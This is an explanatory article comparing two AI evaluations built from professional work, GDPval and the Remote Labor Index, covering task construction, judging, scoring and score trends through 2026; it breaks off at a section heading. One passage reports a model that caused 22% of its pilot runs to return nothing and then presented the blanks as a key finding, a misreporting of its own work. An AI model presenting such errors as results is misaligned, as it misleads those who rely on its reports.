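# Evaluations of AI built from real paid work, and why their verdicts differ

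## Why AI is tested on paid work

Older tests had shown that AI models could answer very hard questions, but had not settled whether a model could do a job. In an evaluation built from paid work, researchers give a model a piece of professional work that a person has already completed, then compare the two results. Two large evaluations of this kind came out within about a month of each other in autumn 2025. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published GDPval, whose tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, published the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which consists mostly of projects that freelancers had done for clients.

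### From exams to jobs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so researchers can use it to compare one model with another, or this year's models with last year's. For a long time, most benchmarks were exams. MMLU, which is widely used, consists of exam-style questions in dozens of subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam is newer and much harder. Scores have risen quickly. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its newest model, lists a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

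Exams are popular partly because they are cheap to mark. When each question has one agreed answer, a program can score thousands in minutes without an expert. According to *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, people who worked on language models in 2016 tended not to think the models could do economically useful tasks. They may therefore have deliberately settled for simple, inexpensive tests as stand-ins for such tasks.

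A high score on a substitute for real work, such as an exam, is limited evidence that a model can do the work itself. An exam question includes all the information needed to answer it, and the task ends with the answer. An accountant closing a company's books has to notice that an invoice is missing and produce a file that somebody else can use. Partial success also counts for less at work. A score of 65% is usually enough to pass an exam. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and the best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. Epoch would have rejected every piece of that work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

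Test-makers moved towards paid work in stages. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) traces the progression from MMLU to SWE-Bench, in which a model fixes bugs in software, and then to SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming projects. Those projects had the main element of a test built from paid work, a price set by a client, but they covered only one trade. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) objects that many benchmarks for AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer are similarly narrow, measuring software engineering or basic computer use in isolation, and so offer little insight into the automation of work in general.

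### Two explanations for the gap

Hong and colleagues describe a "productivity paradox" in which AI overtakes people on more and more benchmarks, but its economic impact seems to grow more slowly. There are two main explanations, and much of the argument over GDPval and RLI is about which one is right.

According to the measurement explanation, AI's economic effects are small because benchmarks overstate what it can do in real work. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks might do this. Designers often calibrate them against earlier AI models, without a human standard, and favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train a model towards a particular benchmark, much as a school can drill its pupils for a college entrance exam.

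In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the blanks as a key finding about what those models could do. A model may answer exam questions about experimental design correctly and still make this mistake, because the exam never requires it to examine its own flawed results and work out what went wrong. The problem persists in newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, on Epoch's work tasks, and none met the standard for employees.

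This view has stronger and weaker forms. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evaluation gap" and warns, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility. Windows on Theory's blog post *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) proposes a milder version, in which a "messiness tax" shortens the tasks models can handle when they move from benchmarks to the real world, but may shorten them by a constant fraction. If that fraction were one half, a model that manages eight-hour tasks on a benchmark would manage four-hour tasks in an office. Benchmarks would then overstate the level of ability but still show its rate of growth correctly.

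The slow-adoption explanation assumes instead that AI can already do the work, and that its effects are small because organisations take time to use it. Suppose an insurer has a model that drafts correct replies to almost all of its customers' claims. The company still has to connect the model to an old records system and decide who is responsible when a reply is wrong. Until then, its staff keep writing the replies themselves, and the model has no effect on the company's output.

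*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) argues that adoption rates and GDP growth are lagging indicators, and that testing directly what models can do would give earlier notice. It cites electricity, airplanes and computers, which took years or decades to spread through the economy because their spread required changes in regulation, culture and procedure. In a Substack newsletter, the commentator daveshap says more bluntly that the bottleneck is "the inertia of the enterprise".

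Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, reached nearly 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In the slow-adoption explanation, the slower stage is the one that follows, when an organisation has to rearrange its work around the new tool.

Both explanations can be partly true, but they imply different test results. If benchmarks overstate ability, a model's results should drop when it has to do complete, realistic jobs, but if slow organisations are the whole problem, the results should hold up. A test on real work could therefore, in principle, help to tell the two apart. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes the simplest form of this test, which is to pick tasks that people regularly do at work, see how well AI does them,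 and check again as the models improve.

In practice the inference is less certain, because a poor result could also come from an unusual choice of jobs or from giving the AI bad tools, and a good result could come from jobs that somebody tidied up beforehand.

### The parts of a test on paid work

A small invented job shows how such a test works. A bakery wants a one-page price list for the cafés it supplies. The owner writes a half-page description of the work, called the *brief*, with instructions to set each price 30% above cost and use the bakery's colours. The owner also provides two input files, a spreadsheet of costs and a picture of the logo. A freelance designer spends five hours on the job and sends back a print-ready PDF. This is the *deliverable*, the finished product that a client or employer receives. In other jobs it might be a report, a video or a 3D model.

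To turn the job into a test, researchers set the designer's PDF aside and give an AI the same brief and files. Judges then compare what the AI produces with the *reference deliverable*, which is the professional's finished work, in this case the designer's PDF.

A language model that can only write a reply could describe a good price list but could not open the spreadsheet or make the PDF. That takes an *agent*, a model that works through many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or desktop software. The agent reads the costs, calculates the prices and lays out the page. If all goes well, it then checks the page, finds that the logo covers the bottom row and moves the logo.

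The *scaffold* is the software around the model that lets it carry out these steps. It supplies the tools and instructions, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, and repeats the loop until the model finishes or runs out of time. If the scaffold includes no program that can open the logo file, the price list will lack the logo, however capable the model is. Brand and Burnham (2026), who reviewed GDPval, RLI and a third benchmark for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that such details can greatly affect a model's performance.

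The reference deliverable sets this design apart from an exam. The bakery's owner can understand "as good as the price list I paid for" more easily than a mark of 74% on Humanity's Last Exam. Researchers also know what the deliverable cost and how many hours it took, so they can state results in money and time, the units that matter to a business. The comparison also covers the whole job. In its announcement of RLI, Scale AI says it wanted to find out whether an AI can "be the freelancer", rather than help a freelancer with parts of a project.

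These tests still leave out part of the real job. The bakery's owner might have phoned halfway through to say that the cafés wanted prices per dozen. In both GDPval and RLI, the AI gets the brief once, works alone and hands in a result.

### Two headlines from autumn 2025

Patwardhan and colleagues report that the best model on GDPval was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues found that the best agent on RLI, a commercial product named Manus, matched the professional on 2.5% of 240 projects. OpenAI wrote of its GDPval results that the best models were already approaching the quality of industry experts' work. Scale AI wrote that its RLI data did not support the fear of imminent, widespread automation.

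The two headline figures can both be right because they measure different things on different work, so the ratio between them doesn't measure how good AI is. GDPval's figure is a *win-or-tie rate*, the share of comparisons in which an expert prefers the AI's deliverable or sees no difference in quality. RLI's figure is an *automation rate*, the share of projects in which the AI's deliverable is at least as good as the reference and a reasonable client would accept it. GDPval is largely office research and writing, whereas RLI leans towards design, video and other work that a judge has to look at or listen to.

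Differences in model strength cannot explain the gap either, because the first round of both evaluations included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. OpenAI singled out GPT-5 for its accuracy on GDPval, but it completed only 1.7% of the projects on RLI.

Both scores have since risen steeply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% for that model on GDPval. The best automation rate on RLI had reached 41.3% by November 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Better models are probably only part of the reason. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported an earlier jump on RLI, to 15.8%, but the new models had also been given stronger scaffolds than their predecessors. The 2.5% therefore measures what the agents of 2025 could do with the tools they had then, and is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

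The two evaluations differ in several parts, and each part could account for some of the distance between their scores:

- The work itself. OpenAI started from the industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose, within each, the mainly digital occupations that account for the most pay in total. The makers of RLI started from the job categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers.
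- The completeness of the brief. The two are close here, since both supply everything the job requires. Experts devised GDPval's tasks for the test, however, while most RLI briefs come from projects that already existed.
- The length of the work. A GDPval task takes a professional seven hours on average and an RLI project almost 29, although half of the RLI projects take 11.5 hours or less.
- The files. GDPval mostly calls for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Many RLI projects call for animations, sound or 3D models.
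- The judging. GDPval's experts rank deliverables without knowing which one came from an AI. RLI's evaluators know which deliverable is the reference, and they take the position of a client who has to accept or refuse the other.
- The tools. For GDPval, OpenAI ran its models with web search and the ability to execute code, much as in ChatGPT. In the first round of RLI, some agents operated a whole desktop, others had a command line, and Manus came with a scaffold of its own.

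## How GDPval works and what it found

GDPval's full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of its 44 occupations. The published scores come from the 220 public tasks, five per occupation, which OpenAI calls the *gold subset*.

### Building a task

One task comes from a private golf club in Hawaii that lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The club's concierges handle the bookings. The brief, which Patwardhan and colleagues reproduce on a conference poster, asks for a standard operating procedure that takes the concierge team through a booking step by step. It has to be a PDF that looks professional and works both in print and on a screen. Two Word files come with the brief, one listing the steps and the other containing the screenshots for the PDF.

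The experts who wrote GDPval's tasks had each worked in their occupation for at least four years, and for 14 years on average. Patwardhan and colleagues report that about one applicant in ten passed the screening, which included a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each person who passed then wrote a practice task and revised it until an experienced reviewer approved it.

The expert who writes the brief and gathers the input files also produces the deliverable that the AI's work is compared with. This probably gives the human deliverable some advantage, because its maker already knows what every instruction means.

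A GDPval task reconstructs a job, sometimes very closely. OpenAI describes the deliverables as either existing pieces of work or "similarly constructed" ones. Task authors had to leave out personal and confidential information, and they replaced any that a reviewer spotted with realistic fictional data.

OpenAI's own models then screened every task for likely problems, such as a missing file, a poor match with the occupation or a job that looked like only five minutes' work. The task's writer could ignore these flags. Next, a generalist confirmed that the task met the project's rules. A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether it was typical of the work and whether a colleague could complete it with only the information provided. Another expert then worked with the writer until the task met OpenAI's standard. Each task received at least three human reviews, and five on average.

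Experts rated the tasks in the gold subset 4.5 out of 5 on average for how well they represent the occupation. The reviews also made the tasks tidier than much real work, because a task that depended on a phone call or on knowing the boss's habits would have to be rewritten to pass.

OpenAI assigns each GDPval task a dollar value by multiplying the hours it would take by the median hourly wage in the occupation, since no client paid for the task. The task's author estimates the hours, and reviewers from the occupation check the estimate. If the author estimates five hours for a procedure document and the median wage is $20 an hour, the task counts as $100 of work.

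The average task in the gold subset is worth $398 by this method, but half are worth less than $175. Patwardhan and colleagues think the wage figures probably understate what people this experienced would cost. The method also cannot show that anybody would have paid for the deliverable, as a freelancer's fee does.

### Ranking the deliverables

In the 2025 round, OpenAI ran each model three times on every task in the gold subset, and three experts assessed each result. That gave each model nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

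The judges work in the same occupation as the task's author. For the golf-club task, a judge with experience as a concierge reads the brief, opens the two Word files and looks at the competing PDFs. The judge ranks the PDFs by how well they meet the request and explains the choice in writing. One comparison takes more than an hour on average. The deliverables are unlabeled, but a model's style may sometimes reveal which one is the AI's.

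Each comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss for the AI. Some published GDPval scores count both wins and ties, and others count only wins, so the same model can appear with two quite different percentages. Epoch AI's GDPval page shows the wins-only figure by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative.

### The 2025 results

OpenAI tested seven models: four of its own (GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude scored highest, matching or beating the experts in 47.6% of the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues described this as "just over half" in the original paper, which does not fit the figure. They changed it to "just under half" in the revised version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

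GPT-5 was second with 38.8%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*, which uses figures from OpenAI's chart. In that chart, o3 scored 34.1% and GPT-4o was last with 12.4%, well behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. In a separate table in the paper, o4-mini scored about 29%.

The score of OpenAI's best model roughly tripled in little more than a year, from GPT-4o in spring 2024 to GPT-5 in summer 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly linear over time.

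Of the two leading models, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions carefully and getting calculations right. Claude led on tasks that called for PDFs, spreadsheets or slides, and GPT-5 led on those that called for plain text.

Appearance matters in GDPval because the judges choose the better deliverable as a whole, and many consider style and layout as well as correctness. A financial summary with correct totals can lose to an equally correct one that is easier to read. This is reasonable, since a manager would also prefer the clearer document, but it means that Claude's lead of almost nine points over GPT-5 does not prove that Claude made fewer mistakes.

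The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. In government, retail and wholesale trade, the strongest models nearly matched the professionals, but in some other sectors every model did poorly.

### Why experts preferred the professional's work

OpenAI used an AI model to sort the judges' written explanations by type of error. The most common reason for rejecting an AI's deliverable was that it did not follow the instructions.

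A task brief can contain many instructions. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page by Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of GDPval, includes a task for the audio technician of a touring band. The technician must draw a one-page stage plan for the tour's venues, as a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom. The brief specifies which of the five musicians need a microphone and where the drummer's monitor speaker should stand, and the speakers must be numbered counterclockwise from stage right. If the plan left out one speaker, the crew at the next venue would set up the stage wrongly, even if the drawing looked good.

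The revised paper breaks the errors of four models down into subtypes. Added together, they give these shares of each model's deliverables:

| Reason for losing | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

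Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files, ignored the data in the input files or used the wrong format. Gemini left out a requested deliverable in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.8% for Claude. All four models made factual errors less often than they failed to follow instructions, though each sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

The two versions of the paper differ on why GPT-5 lost. In the original, Patwardhan and colleagues write that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting and had the fewest problems following instructions. In the revised breakdown, GPT-5 lost more often because it failed to follow instructions than because of formatting, and Claude made slightly fewer instruction errors. The evidence that Gemini and Grok were worse at following instructions is much stronger than the evidence for ranking GPT-5 above Claude or the reverse.

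These categories also leave most of the losses unexplained. They cover about 15% of Claude's deliverables, but the judges preferred the professional's work in about 52% of comparisons. OpenAI assigned no category when a judge's reason was unclear. A deliverable could also lose without any serious fault. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often judged its work acceptable but the professional's stronger.

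### Scores since 2025

The win-or-tie rate rose quickly after the first round. In December 2025, less than three months after GDPval's release, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 70.9% for the new model, as judged by human experts, and 74.1% for its Pro version. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 its first model to perform at or above the level of a human expert. The revised ICLR paper's main results still cover the original seven models, but Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster gives an updated top score of roughly 74%.

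OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported 83.0% in March 2026. The following month, OpenAI published the 84.9% for GPT-5.5 together with scores for two competitors.

| Reported | Model | Wins or ties | Wins only |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% |
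| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | – |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | – |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the win-or-tie rate rose by 32 points, but clear wins, which OpenAI reports in an appendix, rose by only 14. The rest of the increase came from ties, which went from about 3% of comparisons to 21%. The AI's work may have become harder to tell apart from the professional's, or the judges may have become more willing to call a tie.

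Ties push the win-or-tie rate that represents parity with the experts above 50%, the line the conference poster uses. If judges compared two equally good professionals and called a fifth of the comparisons ties, each professional would win 40% and tie 20%, for a win-or-tie rate of 60%. GPT-5.2 also passes this stricter test, since it won 49.8% of its comparisons and lost 29.1%.

The models did not all work under the same conditions either. GPT-5.2 had new tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher effort setting than GPT-5.2, and a higher setting lets a model reason for longer. In 2025, raising the effort setting improved GPT-5's score by up to six points.

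Developers can also train a model for the test. OpenAI gave an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see whether its GDPval score would rise, and it did. According to the measurement explanation, such training is one way a benchmark can come to overstate ability. The later gains could still reflect real improvement, because the same training could make a model better at office work in general.

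Ties or settings alone can't explain most of the rise from 2025 to 2026. On a version of the measure without ties, GPT-5.2 scored 61.0% and GPT-5 scored 37.1%. Differences of a point or two between the top models are less reliable. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for harder problems, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's announcements of its next two flagship models contain no win-or-tie rate. In July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed GDPval-AA ratings instead, and the evaluation tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, include neither. The 84.9% from April is therefore the latest figure in this series that compares an OpenAI model with professionals.

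### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA uses OpenAI's tasks, but Artificial Analysis runs the models and scores their work. Every model runs in the same scaffold, Stirrup, which provides a command line and a web browser. An AI grader, used in place of human judges, then compares pairs of deliverables without being told which model made each one. OpenAI has also built an automated grader for GDPval but still recommends grading by human experts.

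The comparisons produce an Elo rating, a kind of score that chess players use. A model gains points when it beats another model, and it gains more for beating a highly rated one. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. On the conventional Elo scale, if one model is *d* points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their comparisons with each other. A model rated 100 points higher than its opponent should win about 64%, and one rated 200 points higher about 76%.

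Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by assigning 1600 points to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In late November 2026 the leader was Claude Opus 5.5 with 1866. If the conventional formula applies, the 266-point lead means the grader should prefer Claude's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. Because this compares two AIs, neither the 82% nor the rating shows how often Claude would match or beat a professional, which is what GDPval's win-or-tie rate measures.

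Elo ratings can also make models look further apart than GDPval's percentages do. In April, GPT-5.5 had a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 67.3%, so both matched or beat the professionals in most comparisons. In the GDPval-AA table that OpenAI published in July, GPT-5.5 had 1,494 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 962. By the conventional Elo formula, GPT-5.5 should win more than 95% of direct comparisons. Both results can be right, because two models may each produce work that usually satisfies an expert while one is almost always better than the other. GDPval-AA's different scaffold and grader could also account for part of the wider gap.

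Ratings from different versions of GDPval-AA are not comparable, because the scale has changed. In early June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.4 a rating of 1,503 at its low effort setting. OpenAI's July table lists the newer GPT-5.5 at 1,494, but that rating comes from version 2 of the test. Comparing the two directly would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models had got worse.

Within a single version, GDPval-AA is useful for ranking the newest models, for which OpenAI's announcements give no win-or-tie rate. On version 2.1, Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 1857 points and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1856, just behind Claude Opus 5.5. The margin of error for each is about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 was sixth with 1830, and no OpenAI model was in the top 15.

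## How the Remote Labor Index works and what it found

In one RLI project, a client needs five short 3D animations to market its new earbuds. They have to show the silicone tips, the charging case, the left and right markings, and a stem that comes off so the owner can replace the battery. The brief includes five pictures, with three views of the earbuds, one of the battery mechanism and one of the case. The client wants the clips as MP4 files, along with the 3D models of the earbuds and the case.

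### Buying finished work

Mazeika and colleagues collected most of RLI's projects by posting job adverts in more than 40 categories, including 3D animation, and hiring people who were willing to sell samples of past work. On average, the 358 freelancers they recruited had each completed 89 jobs and worked 2,341 hours on Upwork. Freelancers supplied each project's brief, input files and deliverable, and usually reported how long the work had taken and what it had cost.

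The researchers paid an average of only $41 per project because they were buying copies of existing work. RLI's dollar values refer to the original job. They are often what the freelancer earned for it, and otherwise the freelancer's estimate of a fair price for redoing it from scratch.

The freelancers could choose which projects to offer. They may well have picked work they were proud of, in which case the AI has to match something better than the average freelance job.

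The researchers collected 550 projects this way, then removed some and cleaned up the rest over several rounds. They asked freelancers for missing material and for sharper versions of poor images. To protect the clients, they blurred faces and replaced real company names and logos with invented ones. They kept the client's wording where they could, but gave every brief the same three headings: the work, the material provided and the deliverables. They dropped projects that depended on talking to the client, and projects whose files evaluators could not open in a web browser.

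### The 240 projects

The final set has 240 projects, from fields as different as architecture, music production and contract law. Mazeika and colleagues obtained 207 through freelance platforms. They found 33 as finished work online and asked the makers for permission to use it, what it had cost and how many hours it had taken. They also mention seven projects from rarer kinds of work, including some they commissioned. Since 207 and 33 already make 240, the seven may be counted twice.

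Together the projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost $143,991. The median price is $200, but a few very large projects raise the average to about $633. The most expensive cost $22,500, nearly a sixth of the total, and the longest took 450 hours. Some freelancers did not report a price or a time, so both totals leave out a few projects.

The researchers published ten of the projects and keep the other 230 private, so that developers cannot train their models on them.

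### From the brief to a verdict

An agent on the earbuds project receives the brief, the five pictures and a list of file types the evaluators can open. Its instructions are to make only the deliverables in the brief and to ask no questions. It then works alone until it hands in its files or reaches a time or cost limit.

An evaluator reads the brief and looks at the freelancer's animations, to see what the client accepted, before opening the agent's. A web-based viewer plays the clips and displays the 3D models, so the evaluator does not need the animator's software. The evaluator then gives the agent's deliverable one of three ratings, with a written reason:

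1. It meets the brief less well than the freelancer's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would refuse it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall.

Three evaluators judge each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. In the first round, evaluating a deliverable took about 11 minutes on average. That is short for a project that may have taken a week to make, but many deliverables had an obvious fatal flaw, and evaluators could stop as soon as they found one. GPT-5 attempted the earbuds project and failed.

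### Two ways of scoring

The automation rate is the share of projects on which an agent earns a 2 or a 3. Partial success earns no credit. An agent that made four good earbud clips and a broken fifth would probably score the same as one that submitted nothing. Every project also counts equally, so completing a $200 job raises the rate as much as completing the $22,500 one.

Mazeika and colleagues added a second measure, an Elo score, to track progress on projects no agent could yet finish. Evaluators compare two agents' deliverables for the same project, using the freelancer's as a guide, and decide which agent's work is closer to something a client would accept. If both are acceptable, the better one wins. In the first round, each pair of agents was compared on at least ten projects, and typically on about 25.

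RLI's scale works like GDPval-AA's, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or winning about 91% of comparisons. The researchers also include the freelancers on the scale, with a fixed score of 1,000, and count each automation-rate verdict as a match between the agent and the freelancer. An agent with 1,000 points would be level with the freelancers, and one with 600 should lose to them ten times for every win.

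However, Elo is only a rough guide to how far an agent is from the professionals. Manus scored 509 in the first round, 491 points below the human baseline. That gap implies it would win about 6% of comparisons with freelancers, but the evaluators found that it matched them on only 2.5% of projects. This is probably because each agent's single score has to fit its results against other agents as well as against freelancers. Elo is more useful for comparing agents with one another than for comparing them with people, which the automation rate does better.

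### The results of October 2025

Mazeika and colleagues tested six agents for the launch:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | Elo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | 411 |

The project counts follow from the percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers out of 240. (Mazeika and colleagues write that they use only the 230 private projects for scoring, but the percentages do not fit that total.)

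Manus produced most of its deliverables in June 2025, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the leading result was also one of the oldest. The agents rank slightly differently by Elo score. ChatGPT agent completed only three projects but came third, which suggests that its failures were less bad than those of some rivals. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini means that evaluators should prefer its work about 64% of the time. This is a much smaller advantage than the automation rates suggest, since Manus completed six projects and Gemini completed two.

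The agents succeeded mostly at sound and image work. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. They also produced logos and advertisements. One client wanted two Halloween adverts for Facebook that included recipe pictures, a 20% discount and a coupon code, and the evaluators accepted the pair that Manus made.

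Outside sound and image work, agents did well at writing reports, collecting data from the web and coding interactive charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a web visualisation that required only code. Mazeika and colleagues note that such work is well within the agents' abilities but makes up a small part of remote labour.

Most of these jobs require a single kind of output, which a model can generate directly or write as code. The earbuds project requires an agent to build an object in 3D from photographs, keep it identical across five clips and notice when a movement looks wrong. In most cases, the 2025 agents submitted work that was amateurish, incomplete or impossible to open.

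### How much six projects can show

*Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard maintained by Scale AI's research group, Scale Labs, gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. Manus finished six of the 240 projects, and that count needs no interval. But most readers want to know how Manus would do on freelance work of this kind in general, and chance affects that estimate because a different set of 240 projects might have included three that Manus could finish, or ten.

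With six successes in 240 projects, Manus's score has a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 5%. If Manus could really complete 5% of such projects, a random set of 240 would contain six successes or fewer only about 4% of the time. Six or more successes would be about as rare if it could really complete only 1%.

The ranking of the six agents is much less certain than the finding that all of them had low success rates. Suppose Manus's six successes included both of Gemini's, so that their results differed on four projects, all in Manus's favor. If two equally good agents differed on four projects, all four would still favor the same agent one time in eight.

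Errors by the evaluators could also change such small scores substantially. The researchers rechecked every AI deliverable that had passed, so wrong passes are unlikely to have raised the scores. They checked less thoroughly for work that had been wrongly failed. Two of them rejudged 50 random cases and found no missed successes. A sample this small rules out an error rate above about 5.8%, but not one of 3% or 4%, which would be enough to double Manus's score.

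Even with all these allowances, the agents of October 2025 failed on at least nine out of ten projects. But the result was not precise enough to distinguish a 2% success rate from a 3% one, so reports of a new leader at that level meant little.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores hardly changed for some months after the launch. GPT-5.2 reached 2.5% at its better setting, a newer version of Manus reached 2.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.8%. Claude Opus 4.6, working in Anthropic's Cowork software, then took the lead with 4.17%, or ten projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, newer systems did not always do better, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, below much older systems. But Gemini 3 Pro completed three projects and the first Manus six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

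In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety published scores for three newer models, all with stronger scaffolds than before. In November, Anthropic published four more scores. The intervals below are based on the same reasoning as the one for Manus.

| Reported | Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2–7% |
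| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4–10% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5–13% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | 14–23% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16–26% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 17–27% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

Fable 5's score is also widely reported as 16.1%, for example in Clark's newsletter *Import AI 464* (2026). Both figures are genuine. As The Decoder explains, the evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The 16.1% corresponds to 35 of those 218. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still ahead of every other model at the time. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the Center described the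 22 missing projects as evenly spread across fields and levels of difficulty.

Scale Labs' leaderboard and the Center's own page now both list 15.8%. This fits 38 successes out of 240, so Fable 5 probably completed three of the last 22 projects once access returned. The 15.8% figure is the better one to use because it covers the same projects as the other scores.

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 in July is probably too large to be due to chance, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. In November, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were one project apart. Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and the difference of 56 projects is too large for sampling error to explain.

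RLI and GDPval gave very different pictures of the progress in OpenAI's models. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the win-or-tie rate on GDPval nearly doubled, while the number of projects completed on RLI rose from four to six. GPT-5.5 then reached 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on RLI. These results would have led someone following only RLI to conclude that little had changed, and someone following only GDPval to think that the models had almost nothing left to learn.

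Part of the reason is that the automation rate doesn't rise when bad work becomes mediocre. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of a client who wants a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a long oval with pointed ends) in place of the rectangular one. The deliverable is a 3D model with realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. The Center judged that a client would not accept it, so it added no more to the automation rate than a corrupt file would.

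When many deliverables are almost good enough, a moderate improvement can bring a large number of them up to the client's standard at once. This may partly explain Fable 5.2's result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model is better at coding, reasoning and vision. An agent with better vision is more likely to notice a badly shaped prong in its own picture. Anthropic also calls Fable 5.2 its best model for designing objects and says it can make animations and videos with sound by writing code. RLI contains a lot of this kind of work.

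Anthropic lists the November scores on a product page without saying who ran the agents or judged their work, and refers readers to the model's system card for the methods. Scale Labs normally runs RLI's human evaluations and was probably involved in this one too, because most of the projects are private and all four scores fit whole numbers out of 240. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at its "high" effort setting, which is not its highest, whereas the other three models ran at their highest settings.

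## Which work each evaluation samples

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on RLI partly because the two evaluations contain different work. GDPval's tasks include a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment and a report on an insurance claim. RLI's projects include a new arrangement of a song from a musical and a set of interior designs for an apartment. Neither set is a random sample of paid work. The researchers selected the work in opposite ways, and both methods excluded a lot of it.

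### GDPval starts from GDP

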